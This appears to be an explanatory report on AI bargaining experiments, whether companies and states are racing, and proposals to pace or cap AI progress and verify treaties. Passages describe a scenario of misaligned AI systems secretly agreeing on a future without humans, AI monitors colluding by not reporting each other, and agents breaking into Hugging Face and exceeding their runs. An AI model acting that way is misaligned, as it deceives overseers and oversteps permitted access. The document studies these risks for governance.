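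Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of arrangements that might help and tested six models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best joint choices by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. In the game of Chicken, contracts increased the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and exchanging messages increased it to 26%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

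These arrangements existed only as text in the prompt, so the mediator's success shows that models respond well to a description of a mediator, not that rival powers would find one they both trusted.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* gave models longer to deal with each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from it. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

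At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical use.

Trustworthy signals didn't always bring peace. Claude had a good reputation for doing what it announced, but two copies of it playing each other reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which were also credible, avoided nuclear use for all 40 turns of their game. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, winning 75% of them but none of its games without a deadline.

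All of this is weak evidence about how later systems would bargain. The models couldn't read each other's code or bind themselves to a treaty. Payne's scenarios also pushed them towards conflict, for example by telling one side that its opportunity might not come again. Cobben and colleagues couldn't include Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro when they repeated their tests, because the companies had already withdrawn them. A superintelligence might cooperate much better than these models or exploit others much more effectively. The large differences between existing models suggest that which it does will depend on how developers train it, and that greater intelligence alone won't make it cooperative.

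There is less evidence about how AI systems might bind themselves to agreements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* cites experiments in which language models could read one another's programs before playing a game. Some models cooperated, while others deceived.

### Deals that leave people out

A peace between AI systems could be a disaster for people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the most advanced American and Chinese systems both have goals that their makers didn't intend. They negotiate a treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. Both governments believe the treaty protects their countries, but the systems have secretly agreed on a future without humans, and their successor later kills almost everyone. The systems avoid a wasteful war by merging their own goals without including any human ones.

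The trade between A and B leaves everyone else out in the same way. If people could reduce A's share by 5, A would have reason to offer up to 5 for their consent. People who could do no damage would get something only if A or B cared about them. People would therefore have the most influence over such a deal while AI systems still depended on them.

AI systems could also make secret deals long before they rivalled governments. Developers often use one AI system to check another's work, and both systems might do better by their own standards if neither reported the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the systems is bad for people. Duclaux and colleagues pointed to reports on how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

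Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggested controlling how much AI systems can learn about one another. This conflicts with the case for letting rival systems read each other's code. That transparency could keep them from fighting, but it would also make it easier for them to conspire against the people supervising them.

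## Are companies and states racing, and what could they agree to instead?

The companies and governments building AI in 2026 can rely only on inspectors, laws and promises to settle their rivalries, though advanced AI systems might one day settle theirs by reading each other's code. Which agreements are possible depends on who is racing whom, and American companies may be competing mainly with each other even when they talk about China.

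### How hard the companies are racing

There is strong evidence that AI companies are racing, and much of it comes from people who work at them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

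Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and proposed a plan to prevent it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race but doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from a slowdown that kept every company in its current place. That is a good reason for outsiders to set the rules and check that companies follow them, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

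Anthropic has since chosen on its own to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's goals match the ones its makers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that competition doesn't dictate every decision, but it also shows how little time a leading company thinks it can spare.

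### Whether China is racing

American officials often describe AI as a race between countries. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by the political scientist Matthew Rendall and the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They also didn't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

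Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The most dangerous fiction*, which concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those people probably believe it. Others may be exaggerating, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use a foreign threat to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

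China's public behaviour is only limited evidence about whether it is secretly racing to build superintelligence. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that China has a serious secret programme. If such a programme would stay hidden half the time, seeing no sign of it should lower their estimate to one third. That is a real drop, but it would do little to reassure a defence planner. China's chip shortage makes its behaviour harder to interpret, because a country that doesn't yet have enough chips to race would look much the same if it had decided against racing.

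The evidence also fits an ordinary commercial race to develop better models. Chinese companies are competing hard, and the best of their models are only a few months behind on many public tests. Such a race doesn't require the Chinese government to believe that superintelligence will determine who rules the world, and the case that Beijing believes this is weak.

A mistaken belief in a race can still start one. If the United States rushed to beat a Chinese programme that didn't exist, it would give China a reason to start one, as Rendall and colleagues feared.

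### The case for staying ahead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing. He thought that superintelligence could let a dictatorship make its rule permanent, so it mattered greatly who built it first. He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for extra safety work when its systems became dangerous, while a country level with its rival could not. The leading country could also negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime that a weaker country could not obtain.

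People who doubt that a ban would last can also point out that each level of AI takes less computing power to build as methods improve, so widely available hardware may eventually be enough to build superintelligence. If somebody will build it sooner or later, a democracy that abstains only leaves it to others to build.

Rendall and colleagues thought the plan relied on too much going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that did the United States little harm. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead. A monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States as easily as one abroad.

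Another weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument about using a lead for safety work is that no single company holds the whole national lead. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its closest American rival. If it pauses for three months to work on safety, it will still be ahead of China but behind the rival, which has the same reason not to pause. The country can use its lead this way only if its companies slow down together, so the best argument for beating China also supports an agreement among American companies.

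A country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a chip shortage limits China to 80% of American companies' full speed. The table shows the American lead after one year, in months of progress at full American speed.

| American speed | Lead after a year |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 8.4 months |
| 80% | 6 months |
| Half speed | 2.4 months |

Amodei reconciles slowing down with staying ahead by arguing, roughly, that American companies would lose nothing to China at 80% of full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety. Those aims are in tension, since China may see little point in cooperating on the pace of AI with a country that is trying to hold it back.

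### Slowing the leaders down

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he changed his mind about slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

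Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

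Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. There is a precedent in banking, where some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The second step is legally awkward, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

The third step matters more than its place in the list suggests. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give us an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. In the example above, American companies going at half speed would take two years to make one year's progress, gaining the extra year, but they would lose their lead over China after 20 months. Slowing down less would protect the lead but gain less time. China might also slow down if its companies rely on copying American models, though that can't be relied on.

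In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still rejected stopping or pausing, partly because doing so would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Anthropic is also trying a small speed limit of its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. The faster research is going, the more this wait slows it. If each generation takes 60 days, the wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days and slows progress by about a fifth. If a generation took two weeks, the wait would halve the speed. If it took a single day, the wait would make the cycle 15 times as long.

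A fixed wait therefore slows progress only a little in 2026 but would slow it a lot during an intelligence explosion. It works like the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis, which prevents capability from growing without limit in a finite time. But the rule would need to bind every leading company. Anthropic can also keep using its previous model for research during the two weeks, and a company could make many modest improvements and say that none advanced the frontier.

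In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good safety practices attract staff who care about them, and competitors copy the practices to win those people back. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz took this as a reason not to race on safety and capabilities at once, especially as he thought even the best safety practices were still badly inadequate.

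The two agreed that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants this to apply even to companies that have complied with every AI law, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas. Both thought liability alone wasn't enough. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after the worst accidents there might be no court left to order it to pay.

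### Limiting how capable AI becomes

OpenAI has proposed limits on ability as well as speed. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still valued competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the limits would rise over time, but companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase.

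This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where AI may advance only as fast as the safety threshold does. To apply it, companies need some way of measuring how capable a model is. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* words and the model gives the *i*-th word a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it. Then

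perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

If a model gives every correct word (in practice, every piece of a word) a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own record, although it would show competitors where the company stood. Each company could then promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

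On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's record. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool and wanted to work together on shared measures, but objected to using it as a limit. Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve problems and behave as assistants. Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game and that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

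Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight models that reason step by step, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov was unsure about, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into the methods it didn't cover.

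Halving the speed would still be useful, because it would roughly cancel the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a cap that halved the speed would leave it five times as fast as before. A limit on perplexity would therefore need other limits beside it, and Pachocki's proposal allows for further measurements. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how a model compares with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

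Whatever they measure, companies would have to apply the limits to unreleased models too. Otherwise a company could secretly race past the agreed level, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind makes pacing fail.

### What a treaty could add

Promises among American companies can't bind China, so several writers have proposed international restrictions or a worldwide moratorium. One proposal that Rendall and colleagues list is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

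MIRI has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023, but people could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

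A group of chips small enough to legally go unregistered is too slow to be much use. In a typical training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, but 16 would need about five years.

The main proposals differ in what they limit and how they would enforce it:

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
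|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan for companies | Unsafe practices and the speed of AI research by AI | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Evaluators report it, victims can sue, and a law could add penalties |
| OpenAI's limits | How capable models become before safeguards are ready | At first, companies publish measurements of their own models | No legal penalty unless governments adopt the limits |
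| MIRI's draft treaty | Computing power for training, and dangerous research | International inspectors who track chips | Other members may respond with measures up to cyberattacks and military strikes |

The proposals with the weakest penalties are the easiest to start. A company can publish its perplexity tomorrow, whereas MIRI's treaty would require two rivals to give up a technology that each considers vital. If the treaty failed, its last resort would resemble the deterrence by sabotage that Abecassis himself criticised, though with an agreed red line and inspections to show who had crossed it.

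A more ambitious idea is to do all advanced AI research in one international project, so that there are no rivals to race against. The idea dates back to American proposals in 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Under one of these, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A negotiation over AI could stall in the same way if China wanted export controls lifted before it opened its data centres, and the United States wanted the data centres opened first.

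### Counting chips and checking their use

An agreement on AI would be much easier to check than a promise about software, because advanced AI needs physical things that are hard to hide. Only a few factories make the best chips, and the largest data centres give off a lot of heat. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is still where its owner says it is.

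They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would have to produce a record of the training run that led to the snapshot, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check the record. They could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips.

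Random checks don't find chips that nobody registered, such as those smuggled into China. Records would be more reliable for chips made after an agreement began, and older chips would matter less as they wore out or became obsolete.

A country could also obey a limit on training and still run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, which matters particularly in an intelligence explosion. Inspectors would have to distinguish those copies from the ones that answer customers' questions, although both use the same chips and perhaps the same model.

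Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why this kind of problem can make arms control fail. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, only intrusive inspections can detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections reveal many other secrets. States then have to choose between an agreement they can't verify and one that exposes too much.

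AI seems to fall into this group, since one data centre can serve both civilian and military users. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a forbidden training run might also learn how to copy a company's methods or attack its computers. Anthropic can admit METR because METR isn't a competitor, but that reason wouldn't apply to officials from Beijing. Inspection methods that reveal only what the inspector needs to know would help. One example is a sealed device that reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit, though both sides would have to trust it.

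Better methods would gradually weaken any limit on chips. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 1,000 chips now would need only about four chips five years from now. This is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, although inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips. Rendall and colleagues likewise expected that people could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on chips could allow years for safety research and negotiation, but it probably couldn't last indefinitely.

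### What governments and companies have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries will also set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

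Some people have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline let leaders clear up a misunderstanding before it became a war, though it didn't limit anyone's weapons. A channel for AI could help in the same way. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, China might take it for an attack by the US government, and American officials would need to explain quickly what had happened. They could do this only if both governments knew when to use the channel, and the White House hasn't made clear what counts as an incident or what each side must report.

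The American government doesn't want the talks to lead to a treaty that controls AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 group of major economies not to govern AI. In late 2026, this opposition is a more immediate obstacle to a treaty than any difficulty with counting chips.

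Within the United States, the main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Amodei noted, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. It sets no limit on speed, which is Amodei's second step. Having outside evaluators already working in the companies could still make a later limit easier to enforce.

Congress could pass a law that makes Amodei's speed limit binding rather than voluntary and protects companies from lawsuits if they slow down together. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

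Countries can also take some useful steps without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argued that the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They also recommended bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Sharing control methods requires no inspections and would show that a country wanted to avoid a race. But a method for controlling AI may also make the AI more useful, so companies and governments would have to decide case by case which methods they could share with a rival.
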